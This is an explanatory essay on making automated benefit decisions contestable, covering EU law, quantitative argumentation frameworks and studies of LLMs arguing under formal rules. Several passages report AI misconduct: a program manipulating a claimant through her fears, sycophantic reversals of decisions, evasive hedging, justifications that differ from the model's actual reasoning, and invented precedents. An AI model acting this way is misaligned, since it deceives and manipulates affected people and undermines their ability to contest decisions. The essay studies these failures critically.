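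Vasileiou and colleagues allow for other ways of choosing between arguments, so designers could penalize arguments that leave out an exception. It would be better still to require the program to state in plain words every exception that could change the outcome, whatever else it leaves out. Anna should also be able to open the lawyer's version. The city could then compare the two versions to check its simplifications. If the lawyer's version includes a ground for appeal that Anna's does not, the program has simplified too much.

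### Using the model against the user

A program can also use what it has learned about Anna's concerns to steer her. Suppose it has inferred that she worries most about keeping a stable home for her child. It could tell her that appeals are stressful for families and that her payments will resume in three months anyway. Both statements may be true, but they might lead her to drop a good appeal. The Hong Kong experiment, in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgments apparently without their noticing, suggests that she might not realise what the program was doing.

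If the program's only goal were to help Anna understand the decision, it would not need to look for the argument most likely to make her give up. Under DR-Arg, she can also say "understand" without committing herself to agreeing. But outsiders can't easily check a program's goal, so the city should also limit what the user model contains. To explain a decision, the program needs information about whether Anna has heard of the exception, but not about what frightens her.

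An adviser on her own side could still use a model of her concerns to find the arguments that matter most to her. If the city also runs that adviser, it should not give the program that defends its decisions access to the model.

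## How can an objection change an automated decision?

Even if Anna understands the city's decision, she may still have no money for rent. She needs an objection that the city must consider and that can lead it to resume her payments. European law partly meets this need, but it largely leaves open how she and the city should argue.

### What European law gives Anna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, if it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) explains that such decisions require explicit consent or another specific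 basis, such as a contract or approval under a member state's law. People can then ask for a human to step in and challenge the decision. If the basis is a national law, as it probably would be for housing benefit, that law must provide the safeguards.

Anna's first difficulty is the word "solely", because an official signed her decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) think the word excludes programs that merely assist a judge. That reading would also exclude the city's model.

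The EU Court of Justice made the word less of an obstacle in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If officials in Anna's city nearly always follow the model, she could argue that its recommendation was the real decision. But SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies, so a court would still have to decide whether the ruling covers an office that uses its own model.

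A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. As Metikoš and Van Domselaar report, the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" and said that its main purpose is to let people contest decisions. An organisation can't satisfy this right by handing over a complicated formula, but it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues argued that such explanations seldom show that a decision about a particular person was wrong, so the Court may have approved a kind of explanation that does little to help people contest decisions.

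Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that a person makes with a program's help. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services, which includes public benefits, as one of the high-risk fields.

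### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply to systems like the city's from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the right under Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it.

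However, the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The city could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any. Anna could answer that the legislators delayed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that the city can explain a decision without either. Her argument seems stronger, but the amendment doesn't settle the question.

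The city might also claim a longer grace period. If it began using the model before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, the amendment gives it until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act's requirements.

The GDPR may change as well. The European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating proposed amendments to it when the AI Act's amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

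### What the rights leave open

Metikoš and Van Domselaar identify three questions that the GDPR and the AI Act do not answer. One is whether an explanation should describe the system in general or the particular result. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict the outcome of cases for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system that assesses whether cases have legal merit, gives reasons for each assessment. Anna would need an explanation of her particular result, since a general description would not tell her that the city has found no form from her.

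The law also leaves open whether an explanation must describe what the system did or may be a plausible approximation. If the city's model used Anna's postcode, a plausible explanation might mention only the missing form. Finally, it's unclear whether the city should prefer a model that people can understand even if it makes more mistakes. Someone who values contestation only for catching errors might choose the more accurate model, which makes fewer of them, while someone who thinks the city owes Anna a chance to answer for herself might choose the one she can understand.

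The law is even less specific about what happens after the explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not require the city to answer Anna's reply, so the city could send one clear letter and leave the rest to the appeal procedure under national law.

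### Both sides need a norm

Henin and Le Métayer proposed a framework in which justifications and challenges must both appeal to an outside norm and give evidence that the norm applies to the case. They built a prototype and applied it to credit decisions.

Under these conditions, the city can't justify stopping Anna's benefit by saying that the model recommended it, because that reason doesn't rest on any standard outside the model. Anna also can't just say that she needs the money. The table lists some norms that either side could use.

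| Norm | Who could use it | Evidence that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The city may stop the benefit if a claimant has not reported extra income | The city | The 450 euros and the missing form |
| A missing form does not count if it is not the claimant's fault | Anna | The postal receipt |
| The city should treat similar claimants alike | Anna | The family that kept its benefit despite a warning |
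| A penalty should not cost a child her home | Anna | The unpaid rent |

The requirement makes objections easier to assess because Anna and the city can dispute the norm and the evidence separately. It specifies what an objection must contain, but the law can still place the burden of proof on either side.

The main risk is that the city decides which norms count. If its program accepts only the city's own rules, it will reject Anna's argument about her child before anyone considers it. Claimants may also struggle to say why a decision feels unfair, so the program should suggest norms that might fit a complaint and let people add others.

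### Why argumentation might help

Leofante and colleagues argue that contestable AI needs computational argumentation. They want a machine to explain its output step by step, assess people's grounds for challenging it, and revise its methods when a challenge succeeds. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasons for choosing argumentation, which are that it can handle conflicts, explain results and support interaction.

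In an argumentation framework, people can add a new argument and calculate its effect on the decision. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a disease that the drug treats. If a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, the program recalculates and may recommend against the drug. An ordinary learned model, by contrast, accepts only a fixed set of inputs, so Anna cannot enter her receipt if none of them concerns the post.

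This is a good case for argumentation, but "needs" is too strong. A conscientious official who can overrule the model could make its decisions contestable without a graph. Argumentation is most useful when there are too many objections for officials to consider carefully, or when others need to check how the officials reached their conclusions.

### Calculating the strength of a decision

The argumentation frameworks in the earlier examples only determine whether an argument is accepted or rejected. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and lets arguments support each other as well as attack each other. Each argument starts with a base score, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A rule then calculates its final strength.

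One common rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. If an argument has attackers with strengths a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, their combined attack is

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ).

The combined support, S, uses the same formula with the strengths of the supporters. Either is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is

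- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if support is at least as strong as attack
- b − b(A − S) if attack is stronger.

Suppose the city's program recommends stopping a benefit when that option's strength is at least 0.5. In Anna's case, "stop the benefit" has a base score of 0.5. The argument that she had extra income and no form is on file supports this option with strength 0.8. The argument that she told the city about the income herself attacks it with strength 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the program recommends stopping the benefit.

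Anna then argues that she posted the form and has a receipt. This argument has strength 0.7 and raises the combined attack to 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. The attack exceeds the support by 0.08, so the strength of "stop the benefit" falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, and the program no longer recommends stopping the benefit.

The city can reply with its mail register, which lists only a rent statement in her envelope. If this reply attacks the receipt argument with strength 0.5, that argument falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The combined attack is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.74, and "stop the benefit" rises to 0.53.

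### How reliable are the numbers?

The arithmetic is simple to check, but small choices can change the outcome. If "stop the benefit" had started at 0.55, Anna's receipt would have reduced it only to 0.506, and the program would still have recommended stopping. Nobody can say with confidence that the right starting point is 0.5 rather than 0.55.

Several weak arguments can also add up to strong support. Suppose the city answers the receipt with three new supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.2. Combined support rises from 0.8 to about 0.90, and the strength of "stop the benefit" rises from 0.46 to 0.51. A program that generates arguments quickly could win this way without answering Anna's point. Carneades avoids this because it counts only the strongest argument on each side. Designers who use DF-QuAD should at least merge arguments that repeat the same reason.

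The result can also depend on the rule used to calculate it. Quadratic energy, an alternative to DF-QuAD, adds up the strengths on each side, and small differences between the totals have little effect. If the city had answered the receipt with one supporting argument of strength 0.45, "stop the benefit" would have scored 0.505 under DF-QuAD and 0.499 under quadratic energy. When the result is this close, the program should report that the arguments are nearly balanced and leave the decision to a person.

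Yin and colleagues add a weight to each attack and support for how relevant one argument is to another. Anna can then accept that an argument is true but deny that it matters much to her case. If she persuades the city to halve the relevance of its supporting argument, that argument's effective strength drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and "stop the benefit" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 even without her receipt.

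They also have a method for finding weights that give an argument any desired strength, where this is possible. It calculates how sensitive the result is to each weight, adjusts the weights a little, and repeats. The method worked well on artificial examples, and Anna could use it to find which disagreement matters most. But an official who wants to keep her benefit stopped could use it just as well. Whoever changes a weight should therefore have to justify the change by a norm, not by the result it produces.

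### Letting a language model supply the arguments

Writing such a framework by hand for every claimant would take too long. Argumentative language models (ArgLLMs) use a language model to write arguments for and against a claim and give each a base score. A rule such as DF-QuAD then calculates the result.

ArgLLM researchers call the resulting explanations faithful because the arguments and scores determine the result, whereas a language model describing its own reasoning may leave out factors that affected its answer. Their claim is correct for the final calculation, but it doesn't extend to the language model's part. If the model gives Anna's receipt a score of 0.4, the graph shows exactly how this affects the decision but not why the model didn't score it 0.7.

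*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that lets people contest its results. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and gets a graph of up to two layers of arguments. Users who think a score is wrong can change it with a slider. They can also add supporting or attacking arguments, either in the graph or in a chat, and the program recalculates. They can upload documents for the language model to draw on.

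Anna could use this to add her receipt, as in the calculation above. She could also lower the score of the city's main argument to zero. Being able to change any score is fine in a tool that helps one person think, but in a dispute each side would set the scores to suit itself. Vasileiou and colleagues list some of the missing rules, including those for who starts the dialogue, how the participants resolve disagreements and when the dialogue ends. A dialogue game could supply them. For example, it might let Anna add arguments freely but require her to give a reason for changing a score, and the city could then attack that reason.

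ArgLLM-App handles one yes-or-no decision and one user at a time. Its designers did not report a test with users, so it is unclear whether someone like Anna could find and correct the mistake in a graph.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction in ArgLLM-App changes only the case at hand. If the city's program undervalues postal receipts, every claimant with a receipt has to discover this and object separately, and most of them probably won't. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, the tax authorities used a model that was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. Correcting one family's file would not have changed how the model assessed other families.

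*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a two-stage system meant to solve this problem. In the first stage, before the system sees any cases, a language model reads the relevant policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and builds a general framework of arguments for each. Each argument has a condition that determines when it applies. For Anna's city, one argument might be "the claimant is not at fault", which applies if the claimant has proof of posting.

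When a case arrives, a language model extracts the facts that the conditions mention. The program removes every argument whose condition is not met and calculates the strength of each possible decision from the rest. Users can correct ArgEval in several places.

| What Anna corrects | Example | Whose cases change |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about her | The program overlooked the receipt she uploaded | Only hers |
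| The description of a fact | "Proof of posting" mentions only registered letters | Everyone with an ordinary receipt |
| A general argument or its score | Proof of posting counts for too little | Everyone with proof of posting |
| The list of decisions | The program never considers sending a reminder | Potentially every claimant |

Dejl and colleagues call the first kind of correction local and the others global.

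### How well ArgEval did

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The language model built the frameworks from four clinical guidelines. The test covered nine treatments for each of 360 invented patients, which gives 3,240 judgments. An oncologist helped write and check the rules that determined whether each treatment was recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The scoring was somewhat lenient because the ranges for the three answers overlapped. For example, a score of 0.6 counted as correct whether the answer was "recommended" or "maybe recommended".

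They compared eight versions of ArgEval with the plain language model, which read the guidelines and the patient's description and gave a score directly. They also adapted ArgLLMs to choose among several treatments.

| Judgments that matched the labels | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.75% | 86.30% |
| ArgLLMs, four versions | 84.29–86.76% | 82.16–86.17% |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.32–84.85% | 62.84–88.18% |
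| ArgEval versions that beat the plain model | 0 | 2 |

With gpt-oss-20b, every version of ArgEval did worse than the plain model, and the worst matched fewer than half the labels. With Qwen3-30B, two versions did better than the plain model by about two percentage points. ArgEval looks somewhat better at ranking treatments from most to least suitable, where one version beat the plain gpt-oss-20b and three beat the plain Qwen3-30B.

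The versions probably differ so much because a mistake in a general framework affects every later case. The versions that let the language model choose a starting score for each treatment did especially badly. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a generally good treatment started with a high score even when it was wrong for the patient. A benefits program could make the same mistake if it gave "stop the benefit" a high starting score because most past decisions to stop benefits had been right.

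ArgEval takes much less computation to run, since it uses the language model only to extract facts from each new case. Even the most computationally demanding version generated less than half as much text as the plain model.

Dejl and colleagues then corrected one of the gpt-oss-20b versions using a single patient's case. It had ranked a strong course of radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. The framework already contained arguments against strong radiotherapy for elderly patients, but the arguments for it outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the scores slightly. The program also included conditions that make surgery unsuitable, but it had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The researchers fixed this by describing two facts more clearly.

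These few changes raised the share of correct judgments across all patients from 80.09% to 87.84%, or about 250 more of the 3,240 judgments. This is a large gain from a single case, and it supports the main idea behind ArgEval. However, the corrected version made only about three more correct judgments than the plain model. The researchers also knew the right answers, chose a version with room for improvement, and did not report giving the plain model the same clarifications. Both language models are small and date from 2025, so the comparison may look different with today's much stronger models.

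### Who may change the general framework?

In the experiment, any change that raised the score against a list of right answers was an improvement, but a benefits office has no such list. If Anna's objection makes the program accept any postal receipt as proof that a claimant is not at fault, people who posted empty envelopes will benefit too. An official could also use her case to make receipts count for less, and later claimants would lose without having had a chance to argue.

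A global correction is therefore close to a change of policy. Anna should be able to propose one, but somebody with authority over the policy should approve it. Before it is approved, the city could run the corrected framework on past cases and see which results change. This would reveal many unwanted effects, and also families whose benefits the city should not have stopped. The city would then find it hard to defend correcting only future decisions.

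Anna shouldn't have to wait while the city decides how much receipts should count in general. It can accept her receipt at once as a local correction.

### When winning changes nothing

Suppose nobody answers Anna's argument and the strength of "stop the benefit" stays at 0.46. Anna has won the argument and changed a number in the city's program, but her benefit is still stopped. She may not be able to reach anyone with the power to pay her, or the official who has that power may be free to ignore the result.

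Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, draw on studies of governments and other organisations to describe an accountability dialogue with three phases. First, the decision maker gives an account of the decision. A debate follows, in which the other side can ask why the decision maker did something and what would have happened under different rules. The dialogue ends with a judgment, which can lead to remedies.

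They borrow four kinds of remedy from research on public services. For Anna, redress would mean paying the three months of benefit. Compensation might cover the late fees her landlord charged. The city could sanction whoever ignored the lost letters, or guarantee that the mistake will not recur, for instance by changing how the mail room records forms. Some remedies can be appropriate even if nobody was to blame. For example, the procedure needs to change if every clerk followed it and the form still disappeared.

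Cranefield and Oren also draw on Jonathan Fox, who studies accountability in public institutions and distinguishes a soft form from a hard one. An institution that only has to answer questions has soft accountability. Hard accountability requires somebody with the power to impose sanctions or provide compensation. By this standard, a program that debates with Anna but can't affect her payments offers only soft accountability, however good its arguments are. Arguing with it might even leave her worse off if it uses up the weeks she has to appeal.

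Their example of a full accountability dialogue involves an imaginary earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late because of an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new map. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping flights, which postpones maintenance. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working because of the missed maintenance.

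The operator had the power to impose remedies, which Anna's program lacks, and used it to fix one problem but caused another. A supervisor then had to hold the operator to account and introduce a rule that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance. The power to impose remedies therefore needs checks of its own. Cranefield and Oren present this as a research agenda and have not built such a system. The open problems they list include what records a program should keep and how to design the rules of the debate.

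The city could let the program resume payments automatically whenever the score for "stop the benefit" falls below 0.5. This would be fast, but it would put too much trust in the scores. People would soon learn which sentences a language model rates highly, and a well-written story might count for more than a genuine receipt. The city would make the opposite mistake if it let officials ignore the result without saying why.

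A duty to respond seems better than either. If an objection brings the strength below the threshold, the city should temporarily resume payments, and an official should have a fixed period to withdraw or confirm the decision. To confirm it, the official would have to explain which argument fails and why, and Anna could take that explanation to the appeal board. Some people would later have to repay the money, but this is usually less harmful than leaving a family unable to pay rent while the city looks for a form.

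Officials cannot grant every good objection. If Anna argues that the rule itself is unfair to families with children, the person who handles her case may agree and still have to apply it. The program should then send her objection to the city council, which can change the rule, and tell her that it was sent. The council should also have a duty to reply, since otherwise her objection could go unanswered.

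## How well do language models argue under formal rules?

Anna will probably write something like "I posted that form weeks ago and nobody told me it was missing" rather than "why φ", and the city's program has to work out which moves she has made. Older systems mostly avoided this problem by giving users menus or prepared questions. Language models can accept free text, argue for one side or decide who is right, but they do some of these jobs much better than others.

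### Winning debates and sounding convincing

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSUASIO, a platform that runs Prakken's persuasion game on ordinary text. Debaters write up to five sentences per turn. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves (the five in Prakken's game plus a neutral question) and updates the speaker's commitments. A debater wins when the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts their own.

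In all 192 debates, a left-wing speaker and a right-wing speaker argued about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144 of them, a person debated a model in 36, and two people debated in 12. The people were 13 computer science students, who did not know whether their opponent was human. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations. In the basic configuration, the model wrote its reply directly. In the second, separate agents proposed sentences for each permitted move and another agent picked the most persuasive ones. The third added examples from a database of political arguments.

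Robinson and colleagues ranked these 22 debaters by who won the debates and again by how persuasive they seemed. For the second ranking, 3,234 crowd workers compared pairs of short excerpts and made 9,702 judgments. Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ so that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

A win against a strong debater therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.

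| Debater | Rank by perceived persuasiveness | Rank by debate outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with agents and database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with agents and database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

Language models took the top nine places when debaters were ranked by perceived persuasiveness. In the ranking by outcomes, a person came first and five of the top ten were people. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

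Robinson and colleagues call the ranking by outcomes "logical" and conclude that the models' rhetoric is better than their logic. The word "logical" overstates what the ranking measures. PERSUASIO decides the winner only by surrender, and each debater judges for itself whether it has surrendered, so a stubborn debater need never lose, as in pure persuasion. Prakken's "in" and "out" statuses, by contrast, show who is ahead even if nobody surrenders. The models' instructions also ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, though some models may still have conceded more readily than others. If the city's program came first in such a ranking, Anna couldn't tell whether it was good at making opponents surrender or just reluctant to surrender itself.

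The study has other limits. Mistral Medium, which came second, never debated a person. The study covers one political topic and reports no significance tests. Its models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current models are much stronger. Robinson and colleagues suggest that language models cannot plan ahead because they produce text one piece at a time, but the experiment did not test this. The study does show fairly well that the debaters who impress readers are often not the ones who get their opponents to surrender.

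In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, an educational debating game derived from Mackenzie's DC. At first the model questioned almost everything its opponents said, much like Prakken's filibusterer, so the researchers limited its questions and added rules about conceding. Of the people who debated this model, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for ordinary ChatGPT. The first figure comes from only 28 debates and the second from ten, so they are weak evidence that the rules made the model more persuasive.

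De Wynter and Yuan then had four other models assess the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, these models' agreement with professional annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. When the models chose a winner, they picked the debater whose arguments they had given the higher total score only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

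The paper concludes that models can debate convincingly without understanding the debate. This goes further than the evidence, because the models that assessed the debates were not the ones that took part in them. The annotators also agreed only moderately about who had won. But the results are a good reason not to let models of that generation assess the dialogue between Anna and the city.

### Answering critical questions

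A harder test of a model's argument is to ask the critical questions that belong to the argument's scheme. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses a four-phase procedure to test nine models this way on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer.

1. The model gives a verdict and a justification. The researchers also collect the reasoning it wrote beforehand, where they can.
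2. A judge model identifies the main argumentation scheme and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the defence.

Phases 2 to 4 run once for the reasoning and once for the justification. For each answer and for the defence as a whole, the judges assess whether the claims are reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any of these points.

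This produced 6,778 assessments, each by one judge of one defence. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the disagreements. That rate is good but slightly inflated, because most defences passed. Two judges who each failed 18% of the defences at random would still agree about 70% of the time.

The overall failure rate was 18.2%, but it varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0% of cells, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 3.3%, Llama 3.3 in 50.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54.8%. Llama and Claude together accounted for over two thirds of all failures. Llama's poor result was partly technical, because it often did not follow the required answer format and the judges then scored the wrong text.

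Most failed defences gave insufficient grounds, and hardly any failed for irrelevance. Defences with weak grounds used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often as the others. The models rarely contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright, doing so in 2.1% of cells.

Qualifying a claim lowered the score for grounds because it weakened support for the original conclusion. For example, a program might argue that the city was right to stop Anna's benefit because she earned 450 euros and no form is on file. Asked about exceptions, it might reply that the decision could be wrong if the post lost the form. Its score would then fall, whether or not the qualification was justified.

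In a real dispute, that reply could be very useful because it shows Anna what she needs to prove. The city's rule has an exception, so an argument from the rule should weaken when the exception may apply. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this problem. Nobody in their test was affected by the verdict or could accept a concession, so they want future tests to give the model a role and a real person to answer to.

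They also think much of the hedging was evasive, because the models usually narrowed their claims without retracting anything. A dialogue game could show whether the program had retracted a claim. The program would have to retract "the city was right" before claiming "the city was right unless the post lost the form", and Anna could then hold it to the narrower claim. If it only added "perhaps", its commitments would stay the same and she could keep attacking the original claim.

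The study also compared the scheme behind each model's reasoning with the scheme in its justification. Among the eight models whose reasoning was available, the two schemes differed on 20.5% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. For instance, a program might decide against Anna because it puts fairness above her child's welfare, but justify the decision to her by claiming that penalties make people report their income. She could refute that claim without addressing the real reason for the decision.

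Some of this difference may come from the labelling. Many moral arguments fit more than one scheme, and a single judge model classified every argument, so it is unclear how often another judge would have chosen differently. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was also only a summary supplied by each model's company.

### Can a good advocate sway a model that decides?

A model that decides disputes should respond to good arguments, but the result should not depend mainly on who has the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this balance on 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge dissented in each appeal, so both outcomes were presumably defensible.

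Four models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both sides. The researchers then tested 20 versions of other and overlapping models as judges, each time with opposing arguments from two different advocates. If advocates *a* and *b* met *n* times before the same judge and won *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ times, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ| / 2*n*.

Each advocate was equally likely to get either side, so a judge unaffected by advocacy should score about 0. A judge that always favoured the same advocate would score 0.5.

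On average, the better advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, this rose to between 63% and just over 90%.

A low score can mean either that a judge decides independently or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two more tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties. In the other, they let the model decide from the facts alone, then asked it again with only an argument for the opposite result.

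| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Result changed when the order changed | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60.3% | 18.1% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17.2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 68.5% | 24.1% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 69.5% | 25.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 57.8% | 82% |

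Changing the order reversed more than half of GPT-5 nano's decisions, and the model usually gave in when it was given only one side. It looks the least impressionable in the first column, apparently because it couldn't recognise the better advocates. The larger commercial models seem to decide more independently, though the order still changed between 11% and 18% of their results.

In another version of the one-sided test, the prompt also included Claude Sonnet 4.5's own earlier decision, and the model changed that decision in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Anna would be in this position if she objected directly to a decision the program had just made. Sycophancy might get her benefit back, but it would do the same for someone with no case. With an advocate on each side, the model has no single user to agree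 with.

The judges' decisions depended at least partly on legal content. In eight further comparisons, the same model argued both sides, but one copy had a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. That copy won more often in all eight, although the difference was usually small. But the judges' assessments didn't closely match those of lawyers. The judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on the better argument in only 100 of 180 pairs.

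No human judges took the same test, so nobody knows whether they would be harder to sway. There is also no correct answer to how easily a judge should be persuaded. But the order in which the parties appear is legally irrelevant. The city could easily run every dispute in both orders and send it to a person if the result changed. This would catch unstable decisions, though it wouldn't help Anna against a consistently better advocate.

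### Arguments from precedents

Models can write fluent arguments in HYPO's three steps, but getting them to use only what is in the cases is harder. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) automatically checked whether models invented factors, left available ones unused, or wrote an argument when they should have declined. They concluded that models most needed to improve at abstaining and at following instructions about what not to do.

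HYPO can only cite a precedent that shares a relevant factor with the new case, so sometimes it has nothing to cite. A language model can always produce another plausible paragraph, even when no precedent supports it. If the city's program has no precedent for stopping Anna's benefit, it needs to report this to Anna, because that is one of the most useful facts she could learn.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests whether models will indicate that none of the available answers is correct. It uses 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited decision removed, and asks models to choose the right description from five. In 1,670 items, the right description is missing and the correct answer is "none of these". The city could run a similar test by removing the only precedent that supports a position and checking whether its program detects the lack of support.

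Models also invent precedents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the precedents that models mentioned in written answers were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the laws. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), invented material was still appearing in prominent law firms' court filings in April 2026.

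A benefits office could avoid much of this. It could limit the program to the board's own decisions and use a simple lookup to reject any case that does not exist. The lookup would not detect an omission, such as when the model cited precedent 2 correctly but left out that the family had received a warning. Someone would need to check the factors of each precedent once. The program could then compare cases by Horty's rule and use the model only for the wording. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes projects in Ashley's laboratory that similarly combine language models with argumentation schemes and other methods.

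### Turning speech into formal moves

A language model now usually turns what people say into arguments or moves, and a formal component checks the moves and calculates which arguments stand. Argumentative language models work in much the same way. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that the formal component's guarantees hold only if the model has extracted the arguments accurately and completely.

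PERSUASIO's move classifier made many errors in a test on 60 sentences. The three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on a measure of accuracy that gives each kind of move equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with a neutral question. With "why" left out, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

One of the classifier's instructions was to label any sentence containing "why" as a challenge. Taken literally, this would make Anna's statement "That's why I kept the receipt" a demand for reasons. The city would have to answer a question she never asked, and her statement about the receipt would not be added to her commitments.

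*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors that models make when they translate text into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Several could easily occur in Anna's dispute. The table also includes an error specific to dialogue games, misreading a concession.

| Error | What Anna writes | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong negation | I never said I hadn't posted it | Anna did not post the form |
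| Omission | I posted it two days before the deadline | Anna posted the form |
| Invented premise | I have a receipt from the post office | Anna sent a registered letter |
| Misread concession | I accept that there is no form on file, but that isn't my fault | Anna accepts that the city was right |

The misread concession is the worst of these because it ends the game at once. The formal component would not detect the error, since the rules allow conceding and it can check only what the program recorded, not what Anna meant.

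Translation can also make an argument look better than it is. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model rewrites arguments so that a fixed program can analyse them. In one of the paper's examples, this process turns an invalid argument into one that looks valid. In another, the model picks an irrelevant sentence as a premise. If the city sent Anna a badly reasoned letter, its program might repair the reasoning without her noticing, before she could challenge it.

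Forbidding the model from adding anything would rule out many legally sound arguments. *Know Your Limits*, which compares language models with a logical solver on contract texts, finds that a substantial share of legally sound inferences do not strictly follow without unstated assumptions. Anna's argument from her receipt, for example, assumes that the form was in the envelope and that posting it on time was all she had to do. A strict program would reject the argument as incomplete, although any lawyer would understand it.

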